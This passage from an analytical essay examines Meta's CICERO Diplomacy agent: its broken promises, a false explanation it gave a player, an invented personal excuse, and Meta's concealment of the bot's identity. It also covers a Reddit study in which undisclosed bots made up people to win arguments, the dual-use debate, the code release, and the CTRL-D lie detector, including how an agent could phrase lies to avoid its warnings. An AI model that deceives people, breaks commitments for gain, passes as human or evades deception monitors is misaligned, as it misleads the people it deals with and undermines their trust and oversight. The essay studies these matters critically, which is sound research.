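CICERO's promise to England was sincere if the intent it was using when it wrote the message included support for England, and a lie if it did not. The messages and final orders alone do not show which it was. The episode can fairly be called deceptive, because CICERO gave England a false sense of safety and then pointed out the opportunity to Germany. Calling it premeditated is not yet warranted, because that would require one plan to have lasted through all three conversations.

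In another example, CICERO, again playing France, agrees with England to keep a zone free of military units and soon after proposes to Germany that they attack England. In a different game, CICERO plays Austria and attacks Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asks why, CICERO answers that it expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

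CICERO's design easily explains these cases, even if CICERO was not lying when it made the promises. Its planner gives little weight to its own promises, and its value function does not account for them. CICERO keeps an agreement while doing so is useful or while the alternatives are about equally good. Park and colleagues are right that this makes it an unreliable partner.

Their second condition is too strict, though. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two people who each agree to share a flat with someone and then back out. One had already signed for another place and agreed only to avoid an awkward conversation. The other sincerely wanted to share but then got a dream job in another town. The condition treats both as dishonest, although most people would call only the first a deceiver. The essay adds that how someone backs out also matters, because prompt notice lets the other person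 make new arrangements. It says CICERO never gave such notice.

CICERO's explanation to Russia may be more dishonest than the attack itself. The dialogue model receives the board, the conversations, past orders and the current intent, but not the planner's calculations, so it cannot report why CICERO attacked. It can only write what a human might say in that position. If the planner did predict a Russian attack, the message was true only by coincidence. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions.

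In the third case, CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues attribute the story to Emily Dinan, a member of Meta's team.

This was an invented fact. Players in the archive often mention their private lives, and the dialogue model imitates these remarks even though it has no private life. The team knew about this problem and blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", but a list like this can't cover every excuse a person might give.

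Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. That is possible, but the planner doesn't represent whether players think CICERO is human, so it could not have chosen the excuse for that purpose. Park and colleagues' definition of deception still covers the case, because it includes false statements that come from imitating text. A definition this broad is useful for finding harmful behaviour, but it puts a copied excuse in the same category as a trick to win a province.

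The three cases show that CICERO misled people, but not how often. Park and colleagues call it an "expert liar" and, in The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, a "master of deception". Both phrases suggest that it deceived unusually often or skillfully, which a few selected examples cannot establish. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted fewer broken commitments per message from CICERO than from humans, though their counts are imprecise.

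Park's general explanation for deception in AI also fits CICERO poorly. In Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, the press release for the journal version of the survey, he says deception arises because it turned out to be the best way to perform well at the training task. CICERO's self-play contained no messages, so it could not have rewarded deceptive ones. The dialogue model learned to imitate people. The value-based filter favours useful messages, but it is used only in play, not in training. Self-play could still have taught CICERO to attack neighbours who had relied on its earlier moves.

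The journal *Patterns* published the survey in May 2024. In response, Meta told the news agency AFP that CICERO was purely a research project, that its models could only play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products. This should reassure anyone who feared that Meta was about to release CICERO as a negotiator, but it does not address whether Meta had overstated the agent's honesty. The team's earlier explanation about changing plans is a better reply to that charge. It accounts well for the broken agreements and possibly for the North Sea case, but not for CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend.

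### Keeping the bot's identity secret

CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend was believable because Meta had not told the other players that they were facing a machine. The researchers made this choice, so it raises a separate question from whether CICERO's messages were honest.

The webDiplomacy site tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents. Meta did not tell the league's players when a game included one. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to test CICERO's skill fairly, without players singling out the bot, and to see whether it could pass as a human. When deciding how often CICERO should write, they noted that an unnatural rhythm of messages might reveal that it was not human. Only one player is on record as suspecting a bot, in a chat after a game.

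After the experiments, the team told all participants that they had played with an AI agent and how to contact the researchers. It also asked for consent to publish their conversations. The consent request protected players who did not want their messages made public, but the disclosure came too late for anyone who would have refused to play with an AI.

The concern about fairness was justified. In later games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people who knew that some opponents were bots lied to CICERO more often than to one another. Disclosure would therefore probably have lowered CICERO's score for reasons unrelated to its skill. Testing whether CICERO could pass as human is a weaker reason for not telling players, because the test contributes little to the study of cooperation and requires misleading people.

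The defence that Diplomacy players agree to be deceived covers only deception about moves and alliances. Most players would assume that they are spending two hours negotiating with a human. The team could have reduced the problem by telling everyone in the league that some games might include a bot and letting them opt out. This would still have made players more suspicious, but less so than knowing that a bot was in their game.

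Bakhtin and colleagues mention laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as a possible protection against misuse. Park and colleagues want similar "bot-or-not" laws for AI systems more widely. Concealing a bot's identity is easier to defend in a low-stakes research game with disclosure afterwards than in sales, but players have the same interest as customers in knowing what they are talking to.

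In a worse case from 2025, researchers used undisclosed bots to argue with people on a Reddit forum. The software developer Willison describes a comment in which a bot made up biographical details for half a dozen nonexistent people to win an argument. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules against AI-generated comments but said the topic's importance justified the study. Meta's test was more careful, because the game site worked with the team, the subject was a game, and the team tried to block invented personal details. Still, both experiments depended on people not knowing that they were talking to a machine.

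### Whether honesty helped CICERO win

Goff told Vice that CICERO performed better when it did not lie, and that it had learned, like the best human players, that lies are a poor strategy. He said performance improved even when CICERO told a player that it was attacking them. He argued that such openness makes a player more believable when they promise not to attack. He also said CICERO would usually answer a specific question honestly, though it did not volunteer information without a reason.

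This is valuable testimony from someone who watched the agent develop, but the published experiments do not test it. None of them compares CICERO with a version that lies on purpose. Removing the intents and filters, its main safeguards against lying, did not lower its score against imitation agents, but those agents responded to the number of messages, not their content. "Learned" is also misleading, since the team built the link between messages and plans into the design, and CICERO never trained on the results of its own conversations. CICERO also had a filter to stop it from revealing its attacks, which suggests that being open about them would have hurt its play.

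The opposite claim is no better supported. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that, because CICERO was so successful, its mix of honesty and deception must be close to the best one for anonymous online play. This doesn't follow, because training did not adjust the mix to win games. CICERO's success shows that an agent can do very well in blitz Diplomacy without a policy of choosing lies. But its strength came largely from its moves, so its success is weak evidence on whether honesty gave it an advantage.

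The league was also a poor place to look for a benefit from honesty, because honesty helps a player mainly by making others trust them later, and anonymous players carried no reputation from one game to the next.

To keep its promises, an agent would need a record of them and a penalty for breaking them. In the earlier example, attacking was worth five percentage points more than keeping the peace, while the imitation term favoured peace by only 0.4. A penalty of more than 4.6 points would have kept CICERO to its promise. Such a penalty is difficult to set, because one that is too small would have no effect, while one that is too large would keep CICERO to an agreement its partner had already broken. DeepMind's *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* avoids part of this difficulty by having agents negotiate formal contracts, so a program can check whether each side has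 complied. CICERO negotiates in ordinary English, so it would first have to work out what it had promised.

A more modest remedy would be for CICERO to warn the other player whenever it decides not to keep a promise. CICERO could still change its plans, and the other player could respond. But a warning of an attack or withdrawn support would usually lower CICERO's expected score, so the value-based filter would tend to remove it.

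## Dual use: the safety researchers' case against the work, and the replies

Some critics thought Meta should never have built CICERO, however honest it was. Around the time of the announcement, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked on Twitter whether everyone could agree not to train AI to superhuman levels at full-press Diplomacy. Gwern compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

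The full case against the work has four premises:

1. CICERO gave AI a new ability in strategy or manipulation.
2. That ability carries over to situations outside the board game.
3. The work brought such systems closer, or made it more acceptable to build them.
4. The benefits for safety did not make up for this.

Few critics argued for all four premises. Some saw nothing dangerous in CICERO's techniques but still thought Meta shouldn't have attempted the project. That position is consistent, because a harmless project can set a bad precedent. But anyone who claims that CICERO itself made AI more dangerous must also defend the premises about its abilities.

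### A new ability or old techniques

*Human-level Diplomacy was my fire alarm* (Lao Mein, 2022), published the day after the announcement, uses "fire alarm" to mean an event that convinces someone that human-level AI is near. Lao Mein, a researcher who follows AI as a hobby, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do their job by 2030. CICERO impressed Lao Mein because it made a plan, talked to people and changed the plan in response, reliably enough to beat the average player. Lao Mein suspected that a larger system that worked the same way could automate much of scientific research.

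But Lao Mein conceded that CICERO contained no fundamentally new ideas. Jeff Rose, replying to the post, called it a surprising result of existing capabilities rather than an advance. Eli Tyre asked whether general intelligence might then be another such result. Rose found this too strong. He agreed that CICERO was evidence that general intelligence is easier to reach than people think, but doubted that it added much to earlier evidence.

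Their exchange is about what CICERO revealed rather than what it added. If existing methods were already enough to play Diplomacy well, the danger existed before Meta demonstrated it. The demonstration could still do harm by showing competitors what was possible, but it also gave everyone else a warning.

The essayist who sorted the critics' worries into three groups rejected the two about capability on similar grounds. Two possible exceptions were how CICERO linked its planner to its language model and how it used human play to anticipate people, but the essayist leaned against counting either as a significant advance. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* lists nearly the same two features as CICERO's technical innovations.

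Meta's researchers had already tied planning to human play in their no-press agents, so CICERO's newer feature was the link between plans and messages. This link made CICERO's messages match its plans more often, which is mainly an advance in controlling a language model. It also let a planner with its own goals speak to people, which is what worried critics.

Zvi Mowshowitz and a co-author of the *Science* paper disagreed about how good CICERO's planner was. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Mowshowitz judged from a single game that CICERO was "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". He particularly disliked a turn on which CICERO, playing France, fought for Belgium instead of shipping an army to Britain. The co-author, who had come third in that year's North American championship, objected in the comments that expert players considered the strategy extremely strong and saw more room for improvement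 in the dialogue. The co-author also consulted another expert, who defended the attack on Belgium because it would take a centre from France's main competitor. Mowshowitz then added the objections to his post.

Later evidence favours the co-author. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that CICERO was better than human players at strategy but worse at persuading people. The premise is therefore much stronger for strategy than for manipulation, and Diplodocus already had most of the strategic skill before CICERO added dialogue.

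### Whether the ability leaves the board

Mowshowitz pointed out that a program can write detailed messages to six players at once. A commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI* added that a future AI that turned against people could hold complex conversations with everyone who matters, or even with everyone alive. This advantage is real, but it comes from the speed of computers and the general ability of language models. CICERO needed a separate machine for each of its six conversations and could discuss only one game.

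Another commenter in the same discussion was puzzled by the alarm. The commenter thought CICERO's broken agreements were about as relevant to real life as those in some versions of the computer game *Civilization*, where a computer-controlled player may attack despite a peace treaty because of a random roll. The commenter also doubted that CICERO's skill would transfer even to other versions of Diplomacy. Replying to Lao Mein, the commenter delton137 made the same point about transfer, saying that a team had worked for three years and needed expert labels on thousands of draft messages, and that a slight change to the rules would probably mean retraining the whole system.

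In *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called CICERO "bad news for AI safety" but granted that a game makes the problem easier because it has clear positions, actions and rewards, and the players' messages are short and stick to one subject. The commenter suggested a language coach as a real task with similar features. It would choose exercises to raise a student's test scores and use conversation to keep the student motivated.

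As the language coach shows, Meta's hopes and the critics' fears both depend on CICERO's methods working outside Diplomacy. In its announcement, quoted in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Diplomacy*, Meta looked forward to agents that help people learn new skills and negotiate on their behalf. If the methods work only in Diplomacy, they can't be used to teach languages or to commit fraud. Meta therefore cannot dismiss the risks because the system is narrow while also expecting it to lead to useful assistants. Critics are likewise inconsistent if they say the work has no realistic applications but fear that it will spread.

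Critics could reply that harmful uses are easier to build. A fraudster can measure success by the money received and repeat a similar short conversation thousands of times. Fraud can be profitable even if most attempts fail, whereas an AI tutor has to help most of its students. It is therefore reasonable to expect fraud to come first, but a fraudster would still need a way to predict how victims respond. CICERO's predictions came from a large archive of people playing the same game under the same rules, and there is no equally uniform archive of fraud.

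The critics were right that machine persuasion would matter outside games, though it arrived through general-purpose chatbots that have no planner like CICERO's.

### Whether the work brought such systems closer

The commenter on *Meta AI announces Cicero* who called it bad news also blamed Meta's norm of open publishing for speeding up such work and making it harder to control. The commenter expected deception to make the agent stronger, gave a 50% chance that somebody would make this work within a year, and thought superhuman agents would arrive in the same period. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that superhuman full-press play would arrive in May 2024.

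Adam Lerer, a member of the CICERO team, had written that the team abandoned deception partly because CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation. An agent that can predict the immediate gain from a lie but not the later damage will lie too often, so deception is a poor addition until the agent can plan further ahead.

No quick race followed in Diplomacy itself. In June 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues still called CICERO the most prominent Diplomacy AI that communicates. Another commenter on *Meta AI announces Cicero* had expected a more general model to play without CICERO's specialised parts within a year or two. The software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* let general-purpose models play in 2025, somewhat later than the commenter expected. It relied on general progress in language models rather than on CICERO's design.

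Other groups were also working on Diplomacy. DeepMind published its negotiating agents two weeks after Meta published CICERO, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had a programme to master the game. If Meta had stayed out, someone else might well have built a similar agent within a few years.

Gwern's own views support the same conclusion. In June 2020 he predicted that agents able to negotiate in English would not be much harder to build than silent ones, because language models were improving so fast. After CICERO, he wrote that by 2030 the game would presumably be easy enough for a hobbyist. On this view, Meta brought forward something that larger models would soon have made possible anyway. He was most surprised that the company had bothered to fund it. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis instead credited the result to careful engineering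 rather than scale. If they are right, Meta's work mattered more to the result, but other developers would also find it harder to reuse.

The claim that Meta made such projects respectable doesn't depend on any of this. A commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI* called the announcement "the most depressing thing I've seen in AI". The commenter wrote that the methods were already available, but that Meta was proud of a project in which people cooperate mainly to form alliances against enemies. Another feared that careless developers would find it easy to justify dangerous work in the same friendly language. Mowshowitz thought the project should lower people's opinion of Meta, though it barely changed his overall view of AI.

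Others defended Meta's motives. One commenter pointed out that Meta's staff generally did not expect human-level AI soon, so they saw CICERO as a technical challenge that would not affect later, more powerful systems. This answers the charge of bad faith but not the worry about precedent, since people can set a bad example without meaning to. The essay on the three worries reached no conclusion about Meta's research culture and suggested that it might be no worse than that of any other AI project of that size.

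It is difficult to test whether CICERO changed what other developers considered acceptable, because ChatGPT appeared eight days after CICERO's announcement and had a far larger effect on public and commercial interest in AI. Meta's spending was also already rising. In October 2022 it had told investors that AI accounted for all the planned growth in its 2023 capital spending, though much of this was reportedly for video recommendations.

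### The team's note on manipulation

The warning by Bakhtin and colleagues that CICERO's technique could be used for teaching or fraud comes from a short note on manipulation in their supplement. They describe their work as related to steering language models and aligning AI with people's intentions, and warn that an AI system aligned this way may be harmful because the person it serves may be misinformed or want to do something unethical. They write that in Diplomacy, an agent can manipulate people only about plans in a board game.

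The defences mentioned in the note include disclosure laws for bots and research on telling machine-written text from human writing. The team calls for more research on such protections before anyone uses the technology in the real world.

The team states the dual-use problem fairly and concedes that the method might carry over. But the defences address only hidden bots, and the team itself kept CICERO's identity secret during the league. A customer who knows that a sales agent is a machine can still fall for a misleading offer. In the note, the team also treats manipulation as something that others might do with the method, but elsewhere in the supplement it describes the value-based filter as a way to influence the partner's policy to the agent's benefit. Not all such influence is manipulation, since a sincere offer also changes what people do. However, the filter does not test whether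 the recipient benefits, and the team reports no experiment on this.

### What safety gained

Gwern saw few realistic benefits and called applications such as advertising auctions tenuous. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher outside the safety community, called the result "a rare piece of good news from Meta" in The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*. A reader of Mowshowitz's post preferred that people experiment with such agents while the technology is immature, so that its first serious use is not a surprise.

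Among the forum participants, the closest to welcoming the work was a researcher in AI safety and regulation, who thought the parts of CICERO that describe its intended moves could be useful in a system designed with less emphasis on winning. More generally, people can test and interpret a system more easily when its separate parts exchange readable information. For example, an engineer can compare an intent such as "the army in Picardy moves to Belgium" with the message CICERO sends.

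Gwern disagreed. He expected larger and simpler models to overtake any system made of specialised parts, so safety methods designed for those parts would have nothing to apply to. General chatbots persuade well without separate strategic modules, which supports his view so far. Checking what an agent says against a record of its plan could still be useful, but only if the record determines what the agent does, as it did in CICERO because its engineers built it that way.

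For the same reason, CICERO contributes little to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a neural network to report truthfully what it has learned but does not normally express. When one commenter asked whether CICERO's relative honesty made this problem look easier, another replied that the honesty came from the fixed design and was no evidence about hidden knowledge in a network.

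One reader was more hopeful, suggesting that if cooperation is the best strategy even in a game of conquest, capable AI systems may tend to cooperate. A comment on *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* similarly attributed CICERO's success to proposing mutually beneficial plans and mostly following them. That success shows that a winning agent can cooperate a great deal, but it is not evidence that winning will make an agent considerate. CICERO did not discover honesty through training, and its alliances still came at a third player's expense.

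CICERO may have helped convince newcomers that AI could be dangerous, a benefit its makers did not intend. One commenter had found the news very effective for this, though they thought informed people should learn little from it.

Both these benefits and the harm that anyone can trace to CICERO are modest, so the fourth premise does not settle the question. That premise would matter more for a project whose methods clearly spread.

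### Cooperation and coercion draw on the same skills

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated this dispute in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, where they list three downsides of their own field. Cooperation can hurt people outside the group, as when firms collude. Research on cooperation can also improve skills such as deception as a by-product. Finally, cooperation often depends on some coercion, such as punishing members who cheat, so researchers cannot always separate the two.

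The Nash bargaining rule that DeepMind's agents used to choose fair deals shows how close they are. Suppose two players can divide 10 points if they agree, and each gets nothing if they don't. If the first player receives $x$, the rule maximises

$$x\,(10 - x)$$

which gives each player 5. Now suppose the first player can threaten to cost the second 4 points if there is no deal, at no cost to itself. The second player's result without a deal falls from 0 to −4, and the rule maximises

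$$x\,(10 - x + 4)$$

The first player now gets 7 and the second gets 3. The second player still prefers the deal to no deal, but would have been better off if the first had been unable to make the threat. A promise to help relies on the same ability to commit, but it can leave both players better off. Research that makes commitments more credible therefore makes both promises and threats more effective.

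Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on this danger and on how powerful AI systems that can make credible threats might avoid destructive conflict. One proposal is a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that others threaten it instead of what the agent's owner really values. If someone carries out the threat, the owner loses little. The aim is to improve bargaining by making coercion less harmful, rather than by making the agent a better bargainer in general.

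In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents that interact, two out of ten for helpfulness in preventing human extinction. He gave much higher scores to research on how groups of people make decisions and hold AI developers to account. CICERO belongs mostly to the first kind of research, since it improves one agent's ability to act among others and does nothing to help them control it.

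*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Greater skill at cooperation should reduce miscoordination and may reduce conflict, but it can make collusion worse. Two AI systems that should check each other's work become less safe if they learn to hide each other's mistakes. Whether cooperation is good depends on who takes part and who is harmed by it, neither of which can be determined from a measure of skill alone.

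### CICERO's parts

Each main part of CICERO has uses of both kinds:

| Part | A helpful use | A harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting others | Fitting one's actions to a teammate's | Attacking when a partner is least prepared |
| Proposing joint plans | Finding an exchange that both sides had missed | Steering someone into a move that leaves them exposed |
| Filtering messages | Removing nonsense and statements that contradict the plan | Removing warnings that the listener could use for protection |
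| Tying play to human norms | Acting in ways that people understand and expect | Passing as a person, or exploiting a norm that others uphold |

Prediction is the hardest capability to separate into beneficial and harmful uses, because a better forecast helps with both. Safety therefore has to come from the agent's aims or from limits on what it may do.

Developers have more choice with proposals. They could keep the search for workable plans but choose among them by a rule that also counts the partner's gain. As the bargaining example shows, they would also have to prevent the agent from gaining through threats.

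The filters are the easiest parts to separate because they already do different jobs. Those that remove nonsense or contradictions mostly help the listener, whereas the value-based filter scores a message by what CICERO gains from the listener's response. An AI tutor could use the first kind without the value-based filter. Checking each part would still not be enough. Gwern argued that honesty, like security, is a property of a whole system, and that honest parts can combine into an agent that deceives. CICERO's broken agreements are an example.

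Human norms make an agent easier to work with, but Mowshowitz noticed that CICERO also took advantage of one. Human players often spend the rest of a game punishing whoever betrayed them, which makes others hesitate to attack. CICERO seldom retaliates, but in anonymous games its opponents could not know this and had to allow for revenge. Mowshowitz called such bots free riders. One of the paper's authors confirmed in a forum discussion that the agent benefits from a reputation for retaliation without having to retaliate.

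A single bot can do this without much effect on the other players. If many did, people would learn that betrayal often goes unpunished and would attack more readily. Human players' own willingness to retaliate would then protect them less.

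## Meta's release of the code and models, and what others did with them

What Meta released determined whether outsiders could run bots like CICERO or check the company's claims about its own. Meta published most of the system, but under different terms for each part. The main record of those terms is the README in Meta's official GitHub repository. Ecosyste.ms' *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* reproduces the README as it stood in September 2024.

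| Part | Who could get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Code for CICERO and Diplodocus, including training code | Anyone | MIT licence, which allows commercial use |
| Tools for displaying games and connecting agents to webDiplomacy | Anyone | A version of the AGPL, which requires users to share changes to the code |
| Trained models | Anyone with a password, which users requested by email | CC BY-NC 4.0, which allows only non-commercial use |
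| Records of the games CICERO played | Anyone | Redacted, with only the conversations of players who consented |
| Archive of human games and messages | Academic and non-profit researchers with an accepted proposal | Separate conditions for each award |

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues also put the data behind their figures and tables in a public archive.

Meta's descriptions of access to the models conflict. In its newsroom post, Meta wrote that it was open-sourcing "the code and models", but on its gameplay page, Meta AI tells readers to download the code and "request access to the model". In the December 2022 Q&A, MetaAI_Official wrote that the team had open-sourced both the code and the models, so people could host CICERO on a private copy of the webDiplomacy site.

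According to the README, a script in the repository downloads and decrypts the model files, but only for users who have the password. Anyone could ask for the password, and the README sets no conditions on who may have it. "Open source" is still a loose description of the models, because their license bans commercial use and the usual definition doesn't allow such a ban.

Meta restricted access to the human players' messages more tightly. In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) say that only the paper's authors had access and that they will not release the messages publicly. Players may have discussed private matters, and attackers can sometimes extract training data from a language model. Before handing over the games, webDiplomacy used software to remove personal details. When checked against 100 games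 that people had redacted by hand, the software had missed nothing.

A week before the announcement, though, Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022) had let other researchers apply for access to the data. Applicants had to belong to an accredited academic institution or a recognised non-governmental organisation and apply by 24 February 2023. This was consistent with the promise not to publish the messages, but it extended access beyond the authors. The published models were also trained on those messages, so keeping the archive private reduced the risk that someone could extract them but did not eliminate it.

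Without the archive, outsiders can't repeat the training that taught CICERO to imitate people, but they can repeat the self-play, which starts from the released models and needs no human games.

Meta last changed the repository on 3 April 2023 and later archived it, which makes it read-only. People can still copy the code, and GitHub users had made 157 copies by September 2024.

### What it takes to run CICERO

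In the league, CICERO ran on seven machines, one for each conversation partner and one for its orders. Each machine had eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors, or 56 in all. Brown and colleagues chose this arrangement so that CICERO could respond quickly enough for five-minute turns. Someone running a slower game could use fewer machines.

The dialogue model is fairly small. At two bytes per parameter, its 2.7 billion parameters take up about 5.4 gigabytes, which fits on one V100 GPU. Most of the computing load comes from running it alongside the other models while the planner tests moves and the filters reject drafts. Repeating the self-play takes much more computing power, and the example commands in the README specify 256 processors.

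These requirements would put off most hobbyists but not a university with access to a computing centre. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran more than 200 games with CICERO.

CICERO's narrow training was a stronger barrier to misuse. A fraudster could not give it the goal of obtaining someone's bank details, because its intents are orders for armies and fleets. Adapting it to fraud would mean retraining it on a new archive of conversations. MetaAI_Official similarly wrote in the Q&A that what the models had learned was specific to Diplomacy but that the ideas could transfer. Anyone who wanted a bot for persuasion would have done better to start with a general language model.

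The studies that used the release document no case of misuse. That is weak evidence that none occurred, since the researchers weren't looking for it and a person who ran CICERO secretly would have little reason to report it. Wongkamjan and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the abilities they studied "do not significantly risk society", but they did not test this.

The easiest misuse would be to enter CICERO in online Diplomacy games without telling the other players, as Meta had done. The repository includes tools for connecting an agent to webDiplomacy, and a ban on commercial use would not stop someone from doing this for fun, though the harm would mostly be spoiled games.

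### Testing CICERO and turning it into an adviser

Wongkamjan and colleagues relied on Meta's release for their 2024 study of CICERO's persuasion and broken commitments. They needed to run the system themselves to log CICERO's intents, which they could not have seen through a website that only let them chat with the agent. They thank Meta for open-sourcing CICERO and for access to the human games, and Mike Lewis, a member of the CICERO team, for advice.

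The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported the study through two awards, one of them under a programme called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions. "Friction" here means a deliberate interruption that gives people a chance to question what someone is telling them.

Another group, ALLAN-DIP, used the release to build an adviser for human players. Its *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* is a modified copy of the repository that runs on Jetstream2, a cloud computing service for researchers. CICERO can still play a country itself, but in another mode a person plays and CICERO suggests messages or moves, or predicts what opponents will do. The organiser of a game can choose which kinds of advice each player gets. The group archived its copy on 19 March 2026.

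An adviser built on CICERO is closer to the assistants Meta hoped for than CICERO's own play in the original league was. CICERO's planning helps a human player, who decides which messages to send and which orders to give. The code alone doesn't show whether players did better with the advice. The adviser may also inherit some of CICERO's faults, since a message it suggests can be misleading even when a person chooses to send it.

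The adviser's instructions also show how weak Meta's control over the models was, because they include a password for the model files. Once one recipient publishes a shared password, others no longer need to ask Meta for it.

### Using CICERO to detect deceptive proposals

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, turned CICERO's value function into a warning system for human players. Their method, CTRL-D, looks for proposals that seem too good to be true. It first translates a message into moves, using the same kind of notation as the 2024 study. A proposal has two parts: the action $\hat a_i$ that the sender wants the recipient to take, and the action $\hat a_j$ that the sender promises in return. CTRL-D then uses CICERO to estimate three quantities:

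$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the expected scores of the recipient and the sender. The recipient's original plan is $a_i$, which the method samples from CICERO's policy, and $a_j$ is something the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the promise, and Edge is what a treacherous sender gains when the recipient accepts the offer.

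Suppose Austria asks Italy to send its army in Venice against France and promises to leave Venice alone. Italy expects a score of 20% if it accepts and Austria keeps its word, 16% if it sticks to its own plan and Austria still stays away, and 10% if it accepts and Austria attacks. Bait, Italy's gain from accepting an honest offer, is therefore 4 points, and Switch, its loss if Austria lies, is 10. Attacking would earn Austria 24% against an undefended Venice but 17% against Italy's original plan, so Edge, Austria's gain from the lie, is 7 points.

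An honest offer can have the same values, because they measure the opportunity for betrayal, not the intention. CTRL-D therefore passes them, along with a numerical representation of the message's wording, to a small neural network trained on messages that their senders had marked as true or false.

These labels came from 12 earlier games between humans, with 17,289 messages and 842 lies. The team tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. For comparison, they used Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta, to judge the same messages, both directly and by comparing the promised orders with the orders CICERO expected. They also included an older neural network built to detect lies in Diplomacy.

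| Method | Share of lies caught (recall) | Share of warnings that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 23.8% | 95.0% |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected translations into moves | 30.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, direct verdict | 55.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing orders | 6.5% | 14.7% |
| Older neural network | 17.1% | 26.3% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues elsewhere give the older network's precision as 10.4%, but CTRL-D is far more precise on either figure. It gave 20 warnings, and 19 were correct. Llama's direct verdicts included 412 false alarms, far too many for a player with ten minutes to negotiate.

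The 95% precision is based on only twenty warnings, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The one false alarm was a German offer to Russia. Germany kept its promise even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, and the three values are not enough to decide cases like this.

CTRL-D also missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these, it found no proposal to evaluate. None of the 41 was a lie about moves. They included false excuses and pretended loyalty, so better translation would not have helped much. The team says it aimed to catch as many lies as possible, but its detector flags few messages and is usually right about the ones it flags.

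Such a tool could give players false confidence, because a warning is informative but the absence of one means almost nothing. Before using the tool, a player in this test would have put the chance that any message was a lie at 8%. For a message that drew no warning, the chance was still 6.2% (61 out of 980).

The team then tried CTRL-D on Meta's archive, which has no labels for lies. Human reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the senders' final orders and judged 72.7% of CTRL-D's warnings correct, against 28.2% of Llama's when it compared orders. By this standard, an honest change of plan counts as deception, and the reviewers could not measure how many lies the method missed. Nobody has yet shown in live games that the warnings help people make better decisions.

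Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that work on detection may help future systems hide deception. With CTRL-D, for example, an agent could calculate Edge to find the lie that would benefit it most, then use the detector to choose wording that avoids a warning.

### Was publishing CICERO the right decision?

Much of the best evidence against Meta's claims comes from material Meta released. Park and colleagues used its game records to accuse CICERO of deception, and outsiders needed the models to measure how often CICERO persuaded people or broke its word. Without the release, critics would have had to rely on the paper's selected examples and the memories of people who had played against CICERO.

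This is a strong argument for access, but it doesn't require releasing everything to everyone. Park and colleagues could have worked from the game records without the models. Wongkamjan and colleagues needed the models, but Meta could have given them to approved researchers, as it did with the messages. But a company that approves researchers can choose its critics. Meta's decisions are final under its call for proposals, though in this case it gave the archive to a team that later disputed its claims.

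The opposing argument is that the release set a precedent. A large company published the value-based filter, which helps CICERO influence people, and presented it as a contribution to cooperation. Meta AI hoped that others would build on the work "in a responsible manner", but neither the MIT licence nor the non-commercial one requires a bot to identify itself or forbids using it to manipulate people. The release left safeguards to each user's judgement, although the team had called for more research on them.

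Meta also put the tighter restrictions on the part of the release that was least useful elsewhere. It banned commercial use of the models, which are specific to Diplomacy, but allowed any use of the planning and filtering code, whose ideas might transfer. Restricting the code would not have contained those ideas, because the paper and its supplement explain them in detail. A critic who objects to spreading the method has to object to publishing the research, since withholding the model files would not have stopped the method from spreading.

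Releasing the code and models seems to have done more good than harm. It let researchers test CICERO independently and gave them a value function they could use against deception, while offering little to anyone outside Diplomacy.

CICERO's narrowness made its release fairly safe, but a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model can't rely on that. Meta also released Llama 3.1 for download, and Wongkamjan and colleagues turned it into a lie detector, though a poor one, by writing instructions in English. Someone who wants a model to deceive people can start the same way, without a simulator, a new archive or seven machines.

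## Influence on planning and search in later language models

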